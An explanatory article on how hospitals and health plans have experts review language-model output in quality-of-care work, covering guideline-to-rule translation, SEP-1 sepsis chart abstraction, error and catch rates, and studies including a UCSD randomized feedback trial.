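# Expert review of AI-generated clinical knowledge in quality-of-care work, and which uses tolerate occasional errors

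## What AI-generated clinical knowledge is and how quality-of-care work uses it

AI-generated clinical knowledge is medical content that a language model produces, such as a rule about who should receive a treatment, a summary of a guideline, or a statement about what happened to one patient. A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write new text. The same model can turn a guideline into a checklist and find the time of an injection in a nurse's note. Hospitals, health plans and clinics use this content in quality-of-care work, which measures or improves how well an organization delivers care and is separate from treating individual patients.

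Some of the output is wrong, and the errors are hard to spot. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) explain that the text uses proper clinical terms and appears coherent, so a reader without expertise may not notice the errors. Organizations therefore rely on expert review, which many people in the field call "expert in the loop". A qualified person checks the model's output and can change or reject it before anyone uses it. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, calls the clinician in this role "the final filter". It adds that this arrangement assumes people will review effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

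### General rules and findings about one patient

Some of this content is general, meaning it applies to every patient with a given condition. One example is the rule "Adults with severe sepsis should receive an intravenous antibiotic within three hours" (sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection). A model can draft such a rule from a guideline, list the criteria for applying it, or translate it into computer code. An indicator uses a rule to count how many patients qualified for the care and how many of them received it. Reviewers check general content against the guideline or the official definition.

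Other content is about a single patient, such as "This patient received the first dose at 11:40." A reviewer has to open the patient's record to check that statement.

Most conclusions in quality work need both a finding about the patient and a rule to apply to it. *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language* (Eapen, Adaramewa and Li, 2026) describes a prototype that shows how the two are combined. The prototype extends software that runs rules written in Clinical Quality Language, a programming language for quality measures. It handles coded data, such as laboratory values, in the usual way. When a rule refers to free text, the software sends a language model a yes-or-no question about the patient's notes. The model supplies only the finding in this prototype, but in other systems a model may draft the rule and conventional software may apply it.

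A rule error is a mistake in the general knowledge, and it repeats for every patient to whom the rule applies. The glossary of the eCQI Resource Center, the US government's reference site for electronic quality measures, gives the example of a measure that requires foot exams but may exclude patients who have lost both legs. If a model drafts the rule without that exclusion, every such patient counts as overdue for a foot exam. A reviewer who compares each finding with the record won't notice the error, because the record contains no foot exam.

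A case error is a mistake about one patient's record, such as when the model overlooks a note recording an exam. Case errors can also recur, for example because a hospital's note template is confusing, but finding them always requires going back to the records. A rule error can be found before the rule is applied to any patient.

### The work that uses it

A quality measure is a defined rate, such as the share of sepsis patients who received every required step of treatment. Ordinary software can compute the rate when the necessary facts are recorded in coded fields. According to the eCQI Resource Center's *eCQM Basics* (2026), certified record systems apply the logic and code lists in a measure's published specification to patient data. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the largest US public insurance programs, updates those specifications every year.

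Many facts are recorded in free text instead. Chart abstraction means reading a patient record to answer the fixed questions of a quality measure or a registry (a database of patients with a given condition or procedure). The American College of Cardiology's registries alone have hundreds of such questions, ranging from a date of birth to judgments that draw on several notes, according to *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026). *Quality Measures Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) Methods* (2025), a draft report from the National Quality Forum, a nonprofit that develops standards for measurement, describes this reading as burdensome and often dependent on specially trained staff. Reducing that burden is the main attraction of using a model. Fairview Health Services, a US health system, chose an AI product for its stroke,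 cancer and cardiology registries, according to *Fairview Health Services Selects Layer Health to Automate Enterprise Clinical Registry Abstraction* (Pennic, 2026).

The same findings can go back to clinicians as feedback on their own cases. They can also be used to list patients who are overdue for care, such as a screening test or a blood pressure check; health plans speak of finding and closing these "care gaps". On its page *Quality Measurement*, NCQA, which runs the HEDIS measures for US health plans, lists both chart abstraction and gap identification among the tasks that AI is changing. AI can also monitor the quality of documents. In *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, language models graded the summaries that hospital doctors write when a patient goes home, which clinicians had previously graded by hand.

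How much a wrong answer matters depends partly on how it is used. The National Quality Forum lists uses ranging from internal feedback to public reporting and payment, and calls comparisons among providers and health plans "high stakes". A single abstracted answer can serve several of these uses.

### One finding, from the record to the patient

In an invented example, a physician records severe sepsis at 09:00, a nurse starts an intravenous antibiotic at 11:40, and the billing system posts the charge for the drug at 12:25. The hospital's rule requires an intravenous antibiotic in the 24 hours before severe sepsis appears or the three hours after. This window follows the abstraction notes that the Quality Reporting Center (2015) published for SEP-1, the national sepsis measure. The nurse starts the antibiotic 20 minutes before the window closes, but the model mistakes the billing time for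 the time of the dose and returns, "This patient did not receive the required antibiotic in time."

The first chance to prevent a false finding is when someone approves the rule, before the model opens any record. The rule in this case is sound, but a faulty one could have produced the same sentence. If a draft rule left out the 24 hours before onset, a patient already on antibiotics when severe sepsis appeared could fail the measure. A draft could also start the clock at the wrong time. HMS's *2026 Performance Index Cheat Sheet* (2026), from a quality collaborative of Michigan hospitals, includes a measure of antibiotics within three hours of *hospital arrival* for certain sepsis cases. A draft that combined one measure's patients with the other measure's start time would look plausible, but an expert with the official definition could catch the error in minutes.

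Two safeguards apply to the model's output. Software can require the model to attach the passage that supports each answer, as the system in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* does before clinicians review and correct the values. In the invented case, a link to a billing entry would strongly suggest that something had gone wrong. The model can also decline to answer, which lets the hospital pass the question to a person. Matheson and colleagues gave their models a standing instruction to do this when not confident. Neither safeguard is enough alone, because the model can attach a genuine passage that is the wrong one, or give a wrong answer instead of declining.

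If the reviewer opens the medication record, she sees 11:40 and rejects the finding. If she checks only that 12:25 appears somewhere in the chart and is more than three hours after 09:00, she approves it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this mistaken approval more likely, and AHRQ notes that time pressure and heavy workload contribute to the bias. The agency also describes automation complacency, poor monitoring of a system that is usually right, which can lead reviewers to miss the few errors a good model makes. If the hospital sends the reviewer only apparent failures, she also never sees a late dose that the model has marked as timely.

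Once approved, the finding counts as one case in a rate. If it is wrong, it shifts a hospital's score by half a percentage point among 200 patients, and nobody can detect the error from the score alone. A second abstractor who independently answers the same questions for a sample of patients could still catch it; Matheson and colleagues describe this double abstraction as a way registries manage disagreement. Without that check, the error may remain in the sepsis scores that CMS publishes for hospitals. *25 hospitals with the highest SEP-1 scores* (Bean, 2026) points out that these scores reflect compliance with the required steps, not whether patients survived. The error could also affect payment. By 2023 CMS was planning to pay hospitals based on their results on the measure, having previously paid them for reporting, according to *Changes to SEP-1 sepsis management bundle spark concern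 among experts* (Healio, 2023).

The hospital may also send the finding to the physician who treated the patient. She may remember the case or look it up, and dispute the result. This safeguard is unreliable because the message may arrive weeks later, and a physician who has received several false reports has good reason to stop reading them.

The patient in this example has already had her treatment, so the error cannot change it, but it can affect later patients. A department that wrongly thinks it is slow may press its staff to give antibiotics sooner, including to some people who turn out to have no infection.

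Lists of overdue patients lead to action in far fewer steps, because each finding directly prompts a letter or phone call. If the model wrongly lists a patient as overdue, the patient can say they have already had the test. Wrongly marking someone as up to date is worse, because no letter goes out and nobody later in the process has a reason to check.

### What the errors look like

Kim and colleagues define medical hallucination as any misleading medical content from a model and divide it into a dozen types. A shorter list is enough for quality-of-care work, because the most important difference between mistakes is where a reviewer would have to look to find them.

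Fabrication means stating something the source does not support. Kim and colleagues give the invented example of a recommendation for "Penmerol", a drug that does not exist. Fabrications in chart abstraction are usually more ordinary, such as a model reporting that a patient with chest pain had an irregular pulse when the emergency notes contain no such observation. Because the claim is specific, a reviewer can check it against the record.

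Omission means leaving out what matters. A summary might list a patient's infections and medicines correctly but fail to mention a severe penicillin allergy. Checking it line by line will not reveal the omission, because every line is true. The reviewer must know, or find out, what the summary should have included.

Misreading of time or sequence means attaching a real event to the wrong moment or putting events in the wrong order. This is an easy mistake to make with medical records. Matheson and colleagues note that a time may differ across a triage note, an ambulance handoff, a nursing intake form and a billing record. The Quality Reporting Center's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2025), official training material for abstractors, gives an example in which one entry records the placement of a breathing tube at 16:00 and another describes the patient as "intubated and on a vent" at 17:30.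 The correct answer is 17:30, because the measure uses the start of mechanical ventilation. A model that answered 16:00 would be relying on a real entry but would date the organ failure an hour and a half too early.

Outdated knowledge was once correct. The SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) update the campaign's 2021 recommendations, and HealthDay's *Guidelines released for management of sepsis in adults, children* (2026) reports 46 new recommendations for adults. The new material includes advice to avoid unnecessary antibiotics against anaerobic bacteria, which live without oxygen. A model that drafts a treatment rule from the 2021 text could quote its source accurately and still miss this advice.

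Measure definitions go out of date on their own schedule. The Quality Reporting Center's *Release of Specifications Manual for National Hospital Inpatient Quality Measures, Version 5.18* (2025) announced that, for discharges from January 1, 2026, the sepsis measure's initial patient population would no longer exclude COVID-19 cases. A rule that kept the exclusion would be correct only for patients discharged before that date. The next version of the manual changes the sepsis guidance again, according to the eCQI Resource Center's *National Hospital Inpatient Quality Measures updated Specifications Manual*.

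### Counting errors before and after review

The error rate is the share of model outputs that contain an error before review. The catch rate is the share of those errors that reviewers find and correct. Suppose a model produces 1,000 findings, of which 80 contain an error, and reviewers correct 60 of the 80. The error rate is 8%, the catch rate is 75%, and 20 errors remain:

remaining errors = number of outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

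The formula leaves out cases where a reviewer changes a correct answer to a wrong one. It also treats all errors alike, which is misleading for rules. One faulty rule among 50 gives an error rate of 2%, but the harm depends on how many patients that rule misclassifies.

Hospitals often have data on the edit rate, which is the share of outputs that reviewers change. Software can log these changes automatically, whereas measuring the error rate or the catch rate requires someone to establish the right answers independently. But the edit rate is a poor substitute for either. A 2% edit rate could come from a model that is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers who catch every error, or from a model that is wrong 8% of the time and reviewers who catch one error in four. In the second case, 60 of every 1,000 outputs would still contain errors after review.

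AI output and expert review are both imperfect, so a hospital has to decide which uses are safe enough despite the remaining errors. Even a reliable count of those errors isn't enough to decide this, because their consequences depend on the use. Twenty false entries in a list would take up part of a nurse's afternoon if she checks it again before telephoning anyone, whereas wrongly marking twenty patients as up to date with cancer screening may delay diagnosis for some of them.

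## Reviewing rules and indicators before they are put to use

A hospital or health plan can check a general rule once, before applying it to anyone, to prevent the same mistake in thousands of records. Staff choose a specific version of a guideline, a model turns it into explicit rules, and experts compare each rule with the passage it came from. The experts then run the rules on test patients, approve them, record the version, and repeat the process when the guideline changes.

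An invented example shows what each step can catch. A guideline recommends bowel cancer screening for adults aged 45 to 75, and its previous edition started at 50. A health plan asks a model to draft a rule for finding members who are overdue, and the model writes "aged 50 to 75". The draft looks plausible, partly because it matches the previous edition.

### Choosing the source and making the rule explicit

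The plan should name one edition of the guideline, and staff should give the model that text. If they supply the old edition by mistake, the wrong age limit will match its source, so later comparing the two will not reveal the error.

A model working without a fixed source text may apply standards from other countries. Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, asked two models with web search to propose an update to a lymphoma guideline for German-speaking countries. The models sometimes presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as the current standard of care. The models also audited 28 recently updated cancer guidelines, and the researchers confirmed several clinically relevant errors, including invalid scoring formulas and incorrect staging definitions. A rule that faithfully follows a guideline would reproduce such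 errors, so reviewers need to know enough to question the guideline itself.

The model then rewrites the prose as conditions and actions. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) did this with cancer guidelines from NICE, the UK's national guideline body. Claude Opus 4.5 first listed the clinical terms in the text, then defined relationships such as "the patient has" and "offer", and finally wrote the rules in a logic programming language. In one example, the condition is obstructive jaundice and the action is to offer a specialized CT scan of the pancreas. Each stage produces a readable list, so an expert can correct a term before the model uses it in several rules.

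Quality indicators need the same treatment, because a short definition can contain several conditions. *CMQCIC-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a test set of 76 Chinese hospital indicators and 785 patient cases. One indicator counts a procedure to open a coronary artery as successful only if little narrowing remains and blood flow reaches grade 3. A model answered "yes" for a patient who had no significant narrowing but whose blood flow was only grade 2. If the rule lists blood flow as a separate fact, a reviewer can see more easily that the model skipped it.

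GPT-4o drafted a breakdown of each of the 76 indicators into facts and logic, and experts reviewed every breakdown. Across 20 models, accuracy averaged 77.73% with the reviewed breakdowns and one worked example, compared with 71.31% when each model broke down the indicators itself. Expert review may not explain this gap, because accuracy averaged only 69.71% with the reviewed breakdowns but no worked example.

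### Comparing each rule with its source

Three clinicians independently judged each rule in the NICE study. They saw the guideline statement, the code and a plain-English version of the code together, and classified the rule as correct, incorrect, missing key information or containing invented content. A fifth category covered guideline statements that produced no rule. The pancreatic cancer guideline yielded 40 rules and the lung cancer guideline 56.

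Gupta and colleagues found that most translations were correct and that the most common error was omission, such as dropping the word "urgent". Fabrication was rare. In the one case in the pancreatic rules, the model replaced an ordinary CT scan with the specialized scan mentioned in nearby passages. The model also consistently mishandled an instruction to scan patients before draining the bile duct, because it did not represent the drainage as a separate step.

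Reviewers should start from the guideline and check that each recommendation has a rule, because omissions are common. A reviewer who starts from the rules and looks up their sources may never notice a recommendation that has no rule. In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, the models left out some of the rules that clinicians had written, whether or not the prompt specified the variables to use.

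This comparison is the easiest chance to catch the error in the screening rule, because the age limit is 45 in the guideline and 50 in the draft. A reviewer who remembers the old limit could still miss the difference. The review form could reduce that risk by prompting her to enter the age range from the guideline before it displays the model's version.

Some disagreements have no obvious right answer, because guidelines leave room for interpretation. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 studies of automated guideline work from 2001 to 2025. One study compared two sets of rules for high blood pressure, one built with a structured guideline format and the other by hand, and found that only 37% of the logic was identical. When a passage can be read in two ways, the reviewers should record which reading they chose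 and why.

Software can check whether the rules are consistent with each other. Studies in the review used logic checks to find contradictory recommendations, paths that led nowhere and overlapping medication schedules, which human reviewers often missed. These checks would probably pass the faulty screening rule, since "50 to 75" is logical on its own. They could catch the error only if another rule in the set, such as one for sending out test kits, used the correct limit.

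### Running the rules on test patients

A test patient is an invented or real record for which experts have already worked out the right answer. In the NICE study, oncologists wrote 20 descriptions of pancreatic cancer patients. On average, 89.4% of the system's recommendations for them were right, but it produced only 76.6% of the recommendations it should have. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of these errors to facts that the model missed or added when it read the descriptions, so a failed test does not always mean that the rule is wrong. Testing the rules on coded facts first, and then on full records, helps to separate errors in the rules from errors in reading the records.

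The choice of patients decides whether a test can expose a wrong limit:

| Age of test patient | Answer under the guideline | Answer under the draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | Not due | Not due |
| 45 | Due | **Not due** |
| 49 | Due | **Not due** |
| 50 | Due | Due |
| 60 | Due | Due |
| 75 | Due | Due |
| 76 | Not due | Not due |

A team that tested the draft only on patients aged 55, 60 and 70 would see no failures. Someone who has not seen the draft should work out the expected answers from the guideline, to avoid copying the draft's mistake. The test set also needs patients who meet the exclusion criteria, such as a person who no longer has a colon, and at least one record with no date of birth.

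### The Large Language Expert

*Expertise Is What We Want* (Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Large Language Expert", a system that combines many of these steps. Color Health, a US company, built it and tested it with the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The system identifies the scans and laboratory tests (the workup) that a newly diagnosed cancer patient still needs before treatment.

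OpenAI's o1 model first extracts a guideline's possible recommendations, the facts that determine which of them apply, and the rules connecting the two. The paper calls these facts "decision factors", such as whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes. Experts then review and edit the resulting knowledge base, which is written in readable English and formal logic. They can find contradictions and gaps in it, and when a guideline changes, they rewrite the affected rules themselves, without a programmer who might misunderstand them. The system then saves a new version.

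A hospital can also rank its own policies above national guidelines. If the two conflict, the system follows the higher-ranked source or shows the conflict to the clinician. Al-Dajani and colleagues warn that a local rule may accidentally override part of the lower-ranked logic.

Once the knowledge base is ready, a model reads each patient's record and marks every decision factor "yes", "no" or "unknown", citing the sentences it used. Ordinary software applies the rules to those answers. A clinician can correct the decision factors and then the list of recommended workups.

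The study used records from 50 breast cancer and 50 colon cancer patients. The system processed each patient's records twice, first using those available at diagnosis and then those available just before treatment. One primary care physician, a Color employee, reviewed the output and changed 260 of 12,532 decision factors (2.1%) and 135 of 2,971 workup items (4.5%). The researchers later classified the changes to the decision factors. Real errors accounted for changes to 1.3% of all decision factors, formatting problems specific to the study data for 0.7%, and mistakes by the physician for 0.1%.

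These are only edit rates, and the speed of the review is a reason to treat them with caution. For breast cancer, the median time to approve about 89 decision factors was 5.2 minutes, or roughly three and a half seconds each. Even taking the rates at face value, Al-Dajani and colleagues conclude that the system is not good enough for purely autonomous use.

The individual errors are more useful than the overall rate for designing a rule review. Of the real errors in decision factors, 23% came from ambiguity in the knowledge base. One question was whether a patient had "advanced disease (stage III)", and the model could also answer "yes" for a patient with stage IV cancer. This rule error was found when the system processed patient records, after the expert review step for the knowledge base.

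Another 37% involved dates. The system marked a patient who was 56 at diagnosis as older than 65, although the age limit in the rule was correct. In a second case, it gave a patient's age as 62 when she was 55, but still correctly recommended genetic testing because both ages are under 65. A seven-year error matters only when a patient's age is close to the limit, which is another reason to test borderline ages. The researchers plan to use ordinary code for date calculations.

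Some changes to the workups also showed that physicians disagreed with the guideline's logic. About 39% of the corrections reflected the physician's clinical judgment. In one case, the system recommended a scan because kidney failure and an enlarged heart could indicate that the cancer had spread. The physician removed the scan because the cancer had not caused either problem. If the same rule were used to judge quality of care, that reasonable decision would count as a failure. If physicians repeatedly make corrections of this kind, the reviewers should reconsider the rule.

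### Letting ordinary software apply the approved rules

A review is more useful if the approved rule runs exactly as written. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, tested this approach in a system called MedDEx. Two coding assistants, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote guideline rules as code. The researchers audited the code's structure, tested it on examples from the guidelines, reviewed it themselves and froze it before the evaluation.

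One lung cancer test gave fixed rules and a language model the same facts about each patient and compared how often each chose the right treatment scenario. The rules matched the reference answer in 79.9% of cases, while the best prompt matched it in 59.5%. The models in the study were small, and a leading model might do much better. Fixed code would still have an advantage for review because it always makes the same decision from the same facts, so test results from before approval remain valid afterwards.

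Even good rules give poor results when the inputs are poor. In another test, a free-text profile and a cancer stage predicted by the model replaced the structured patient facts. Agreement fell from 67.0% to 24.7%, although the rules had not changed.

Lu and colleagues state that their checks are not independent clinical validation. The people who built the system also approved its rules, and they could have misread a guideline the same way at both stages. A health plan using coding assistants would need a clinician outside the development team to review the rules.

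### Checking every rule or only a sample

Experts reviewed every one of the NICE rules and the Chinese indicators. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) relied on samples instead in *Automated Construction of Medical Indicator Knowledge Graphs*. In that paper, an "indicator" is a clinical measurement, such as cholesterol, and a knowledge graph is a network of short statements linking such measurements to normal ranges and diseases. Their system covers more than 120 indicators from 38 guidelines.

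Experts reviewed 240 of the extracted statements and found 212 correct, or 88%. If the sample was random, the share of all extracted statements that are correct is probably between 84% and 92%. This estimate is useful, but reviewing a sample doesn't correct the errors outside it. In a graph of 2,000 statements, for example, correcting the 28 errors in the sample would leave about 200 among the other 1,760. The team also uses expert feedback to improve its prompts and extraction rules, which may prevent similar errors in later rounds.

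A table of indicators in the paper contains an error that went unnoticed. It gives the normal testosterone range for men as 300–1000 ng/L, but laboratories usually report those numbers in ng/dL, so the printed range is ten times too low. Software that used this range to flag abnormal results would misclassify most healthy men.

Reviewing a sample makes sense when deciding whether a large collection of rules is good enough to develop further, but someone should check each rule before it affects patients or scores. That is usually feasible, since the two NICE guidelines together produced fewer than 100 rules.

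### Approving rules and settling disagreements

Someone has to make the final decision on each rule, especially when experts disagree. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example from a 24-week study of a chatbot for cataract surgery patients at an eye hospital in Bangalore. During the study, 318 patients and companions sent 1,992 messages. Doctors and patient coordinators checked the chatbot's answers and corrected 18.06% of them. A senior surgeon then chose which corrections to add to the chatbot's knowledge base.

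The experts rated 65.60% of the answers as accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.62% in the last four. But their corrections also introduced contradictions. One doctor approved advice to wait 10 days after surgery before washing the hair, another changed it to two weeks, and the surgeon added the second answer alongside the first. The chatbot then gave "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days", and doctors kept correcting it to suit their own preferences. Sachdeva and colleagues proposed giving each expert a separate section of the knowledge base and showing whoever approves a new entry the existing entries on the same question.

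A later study at the same hospital group found that disagreements can also disappear without being resolved. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine eye surgeons to answer 144 patient questions, in some cases by editing a model's draft. When the surgeons could edit the text directly, they changed only 34 of 144 drafts. One surgeon left in advice to wait one week before washing the hair, although he would have said two, because the draft was "not completely wrong". The model's default can therefore become the hospital's policy without anyone deciding that it should.

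Separate sections suit a chatbot that answers on behalf of a particular surgeon, but a quality measure needs one rule for everyone. The ranked sources in the Large Language Expert suit quality measures better because the hospital decides in advance whose guidance takes priority. A correction to one patient's answer should enter the rule set only as a proposal, which the person responsible for the rule can accept or reject.

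### Recording versions and reviewing again

The approval record should list the guideline edition, the passage behind each rule, the model and prompt that produced the draft, the reviewers, the test results and the dates on which the rule applies. Old versions remain necessary because, as Al-Dajani and colleagues point out, a health system assessing past care has to use the guidance that applied at the time. In the screening example, a member aged 47 was not overdue when the guideline started screening at 50.

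Keeping rules current takes regular work. The US cancer network whose guidelines the Large Language Expert uses maintains nearly 90 of them and made more than 200 updates in one year. Altammami and colleagues describe systems that keep the existing rules for text that is unchanged in a new version, so staff redo only the passages that changed. This saves effort but also preserves old mistakes. If the next edition of the screening guideline leaves the age range alone, the faulty rule will carry over without being reviewed again. Rerunning every test patient after each update takes little effort and guards against this, provided the set includes someone aged 45 to 49.

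A person should also be responsible for watching for new editions. In the lymphoma study, the models' proposals covered only 35% to 40% of the 30 substantive changes that the guideline committee later published, and none of the four changes to radiotherapy. Predicting a revision is harder than comparing two published editions, but the result is a good reason to follow the publisher's announcements instead of asking a model whether a rule is current. Altammami and colleagues found no study that had validated a fully automated process, from finding new evidence to updating and checking the rules, in a working guideline program.

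### How far the wrong age limit would reach

Suppose every step fails and the health plan adopts the screening rule. The plan has 150,000 members aged 45 to 75, including 30,000 aged 45 to 49. In the younger group, 6,000 have already had the test. The other 24,000 are overdue, but the rule never lists them, so they receive no reminder. Staff who check the list against patient records will not find them, because they review only the people on it.

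The error also makes the plan's performance look better than it is. Among members aged 50 to 75, 84,000 of 120,000 are up to date, a rate of 70%. With the younger group included, the correct figure is 90,000 of 150,000, or 60%. Because the reported rate is ten points too high, managers have little reason to question the rule.

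## Reviewing the model's findings in individual patient records

Even with a sound rule, a hospital has to establish what happened to each patient. SEP-1, the national sepsis measure, is a hard test of whether a language model can take over part of the chart abstraction, because it is among the most complex measures that US hospitals report. Researchers at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) have tested a model on it twice, first on old cases and then in a randomized trial.

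### What a sepsis abstractor does

The abstractor follows a 63-step flowchart to determine whether the case passes, fails or falls outside the measure. Some steps exclude patients, such as those who arrived from another hospital or chose comfort care only. CMS also excludes people who took part in a clinical trial or stayed longer than 120 days.

For everyone else, the abstractor has to find "time zero", the moment when severe sepsis began. *Variability in determining sepsis time zero and bundle compliance rates* (Rhee, Brown and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the point when the last of three things appears in the record: a note that clinicians suspect or have confirmed an infection, at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body (such as a fever and a fast pulse), and evidence of a failing organ (such as low blood pressure). All three must appear within six hours of each other.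 A clinician's explicit note of severe sepsis can also set time zero.

The treatment deadlines run from time zero. According to *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, patients need blood cultures, antibiotics and a test of lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness) within three hours. Those with low blood pressure or very high lactate also need 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight (2.1 liters for someone who weighs 70 kg). Patients with raised lactate need a second test by six hours, and there are further requirements for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. The whole case fails if any required step is missed.

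Some answers depend only on knowing which entry takes priority. One question in a 71-page transcript of such questions involved a nurse who recorded a lactate draw at 13:00 while the laboratory recorded 13:05. The Quality Reporting Center's answer, given for an older version of the manual, was that the abstractor should enter 13:05.

Other answers require the abstractor to judge whether the clinicians really suspected an infection, or whether a failing kidney is a new or long-standing problem. Rhee and colleagues note that finding the first mention of infection may mean reading dozens of progress notes, including several copies of the same note that clinicians pasted forward from day to day.

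### Why hospitals report so few cases

This reading takes a lot of staff time. At UCSD, analysts from an outside company made the first determination, then nurses on the quality team reviewed it, and finally a physician did (Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures*, 2024).

*The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting* (2023) examines Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, which reported 162 quality metrics in 2018. This took an estimated 108,478 person-hours and cost about $5 million in staff time. Each chart-abstracted metric cost $33,871 a year, compared with $1,902 for each electronic one. But the hospital had only 26 chart-abstracted metrics, which together cost about $880,000, and metrics based on insurance claims cost even more each. Automating chart abstraction would therefore remove only part of the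 reporting burden.

Sampling keeps the sepsis work manageable. CMS requires UCSD to report only 20 cases a month across its health system, about four months after the patients go home. Of 100 cases that UCSD reported for January to May 2022, 62 fell outside the measure. Sixteen of the other 38 passed (42.1%). With only 38 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 59%, allowing for chance alone.

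A sample this small does not reliably show whether care is improving, and most physicians will rarely hear about their own cases. The sample can still affect a hospital's income because CMS now ties payment to SEP-1 results.

### How often human abstractors disagree

A fair test of a model compares its performance with what people actually achieve. Rhee and colleagues took 80 sepsis cases from three US hospitals and had three people at each hospital review that hospital's cases independently. One was the hospital's official abstractor, and the other two were physicians or clinical pharmacists with an hour of training.

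All three reviewers agreed on time zero to within a minute in 29 of the 80 cases (36%). Allowing a difference of up to three hours raised agreement to 67.5%. When sepsis began after admission, they agreed exactly in only 4 of 25 cases.

Because of these differences, the official abstractors passed 19 of the 80 cases (24%), while the stricter clinician at each hospital passed 9 in total (11%). A hospital's measured performance could therefore double depending on who read the charts. The clinicians' limited training probably explains some of the gap, but the two clinicians at each hospital had the same training and also agreed poorly with each other.

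### The San Diego pilot

Boussina and colleagues tested their system on the 100 cases from early 2022. They wrote the 63-step flowchart as ordinary code, which also handled structured data such as laboratory results. When a step depended on free text, the system searched the patient's notes for the six most relevant passages and gave them to a language model, along with CMS's instructions for that step. The model, SOLAR 10.7B, was small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

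The system and the human process reached the same result (pass, fail or outside the measure) in 90 of the 100 cases. Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance, because both placed about 60% of cases outside the measure. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Given how often the system and the human process each used the three results, they would agree by chance in about 45% of cases. They agreed in 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.45) ÷ (1 − 0.45), or 0.82.

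The three reviewers in the earlier study had a kappa of only 0.39 for pass or fail. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Rhee and colleagues removed patients who fell outside the measure before the review began. The San Diego sample included many such patients, some of whom are easy to classify.

A physician who chaired UCSD's sepsis committee examined the ten disagreements and agreed with the system in four. In two of these, the human reviewers had overlooked clear documentation of a suspected infection. In the other two, they had missed an abnormal clotting test and a worsening of chronic kidney disease. Those errors had already reached CMS, despite the hospital's three stages of human review.

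The system was wrong in the other six cases. In one, the model took palliative radiation, which relieves symptoms, to mean that the patient was receiving comfort care only. In another, it too readily excused late blood cultures, and in a third it got the time of the infection wrong. The remaining three errors occurred because the system had never received certain data, such as blood pressures from an arterial line. Reviewers who see only what the system retrieved can't tell that a reading is missing, so they need access to the full record.

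If the system and the human process were both right in the 90 cases where they matched, the system made six errors and the human process made four. The evidence for that assumption is thin because the physician checked only nine of the matching cases, chosen at random. The physician agreed with all nine, but if one matching result in ten were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about 39% of the time.

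UCSD has since replaced its outside contractor with a workflow in which people review the AI's abstractions. The next version of the sepsis guidance applies to patients discharged on or after January 1, 2027, according to the Quality Reporting Center's *Updated Specifications Manual* (2026), so staff will have to keep the model's instructions current as well as its data.

### The randomized trial

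An automated system can read every sepsis case soon after discharge, so physicians can get feedback on their own patients while they still remember them. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such feedback improves compliance with SEP-1.

The trial ran from December 2024 to July 2025 in two UCSD emergency departments. The researchers randomly assigned 66 senior physicians to two groups of 33, and each physician's patients belonged to that physician's group, which makes this a cluster-randomized trial. Some physicians left or had no eligible patients, so the final analysis covered 53 physicians and 301 patients.

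The system used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. It ran three times on each case and took the majority answer to reduce fabrications. Three people with long experience of SEP-1 then reviewed every case that fell within the measure and decided the final result.

Physicians in the feedback group received an email about each patient. If the case passed, the email congratulated them and briefly restated the hospital's sepsis policy. If it failed, the email summarized the case, gave every reason for the failure and explained how to improve the care or the documentation. The director of the hospital's sepsis program sometimes also called them. Physicians in the comparison group received the same feedback only if their case was in the monthly sample for CMS, and it typically arrived three to four months later.

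| Outcome | Usual feedback | Rapid feedback | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed SEP-1 | 82 of 117 (70.1%) | 145 of 175 (82.9%) | Yes |
| Failed the fluid requirement | 16 of 121 (13.2%) | 3 of 180 (1.7%) | Yes |
| Received the full volume of fluid | 38 of 57 (66.7%) | 54 of 73 (74.0%) | No |
| Admitted to intensive care | 25 of 121 (20.7%) | 36 of 180 (20.0%) | No |
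| Died within 30 days | 13 of 121 (10.7%) | 25 of 180 (13.9%) | No |

After allowing for differences between physicians, Boussina and colleagues estimated that the feedback raised compliance by 13.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4), so the true effect could be small or very large. In a recent review that they cite, auditing clinicians' work and giving them feedback improved the desired practice by 6.2 percentage points on average.

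Nearly all of the gain came from the fluid requirement, which a physician can meet without giving more fluid. SEP-1 accepts a smaller volume if the physician documents a reason, such as heart failure or kidney failure. Failures of this requirement fell sharply, but the share of patients who received the full volume rose by only seven percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Failures to give antibiotics on time barely changed. The researchers acknowledge that much of the improvement may reflect better notes.

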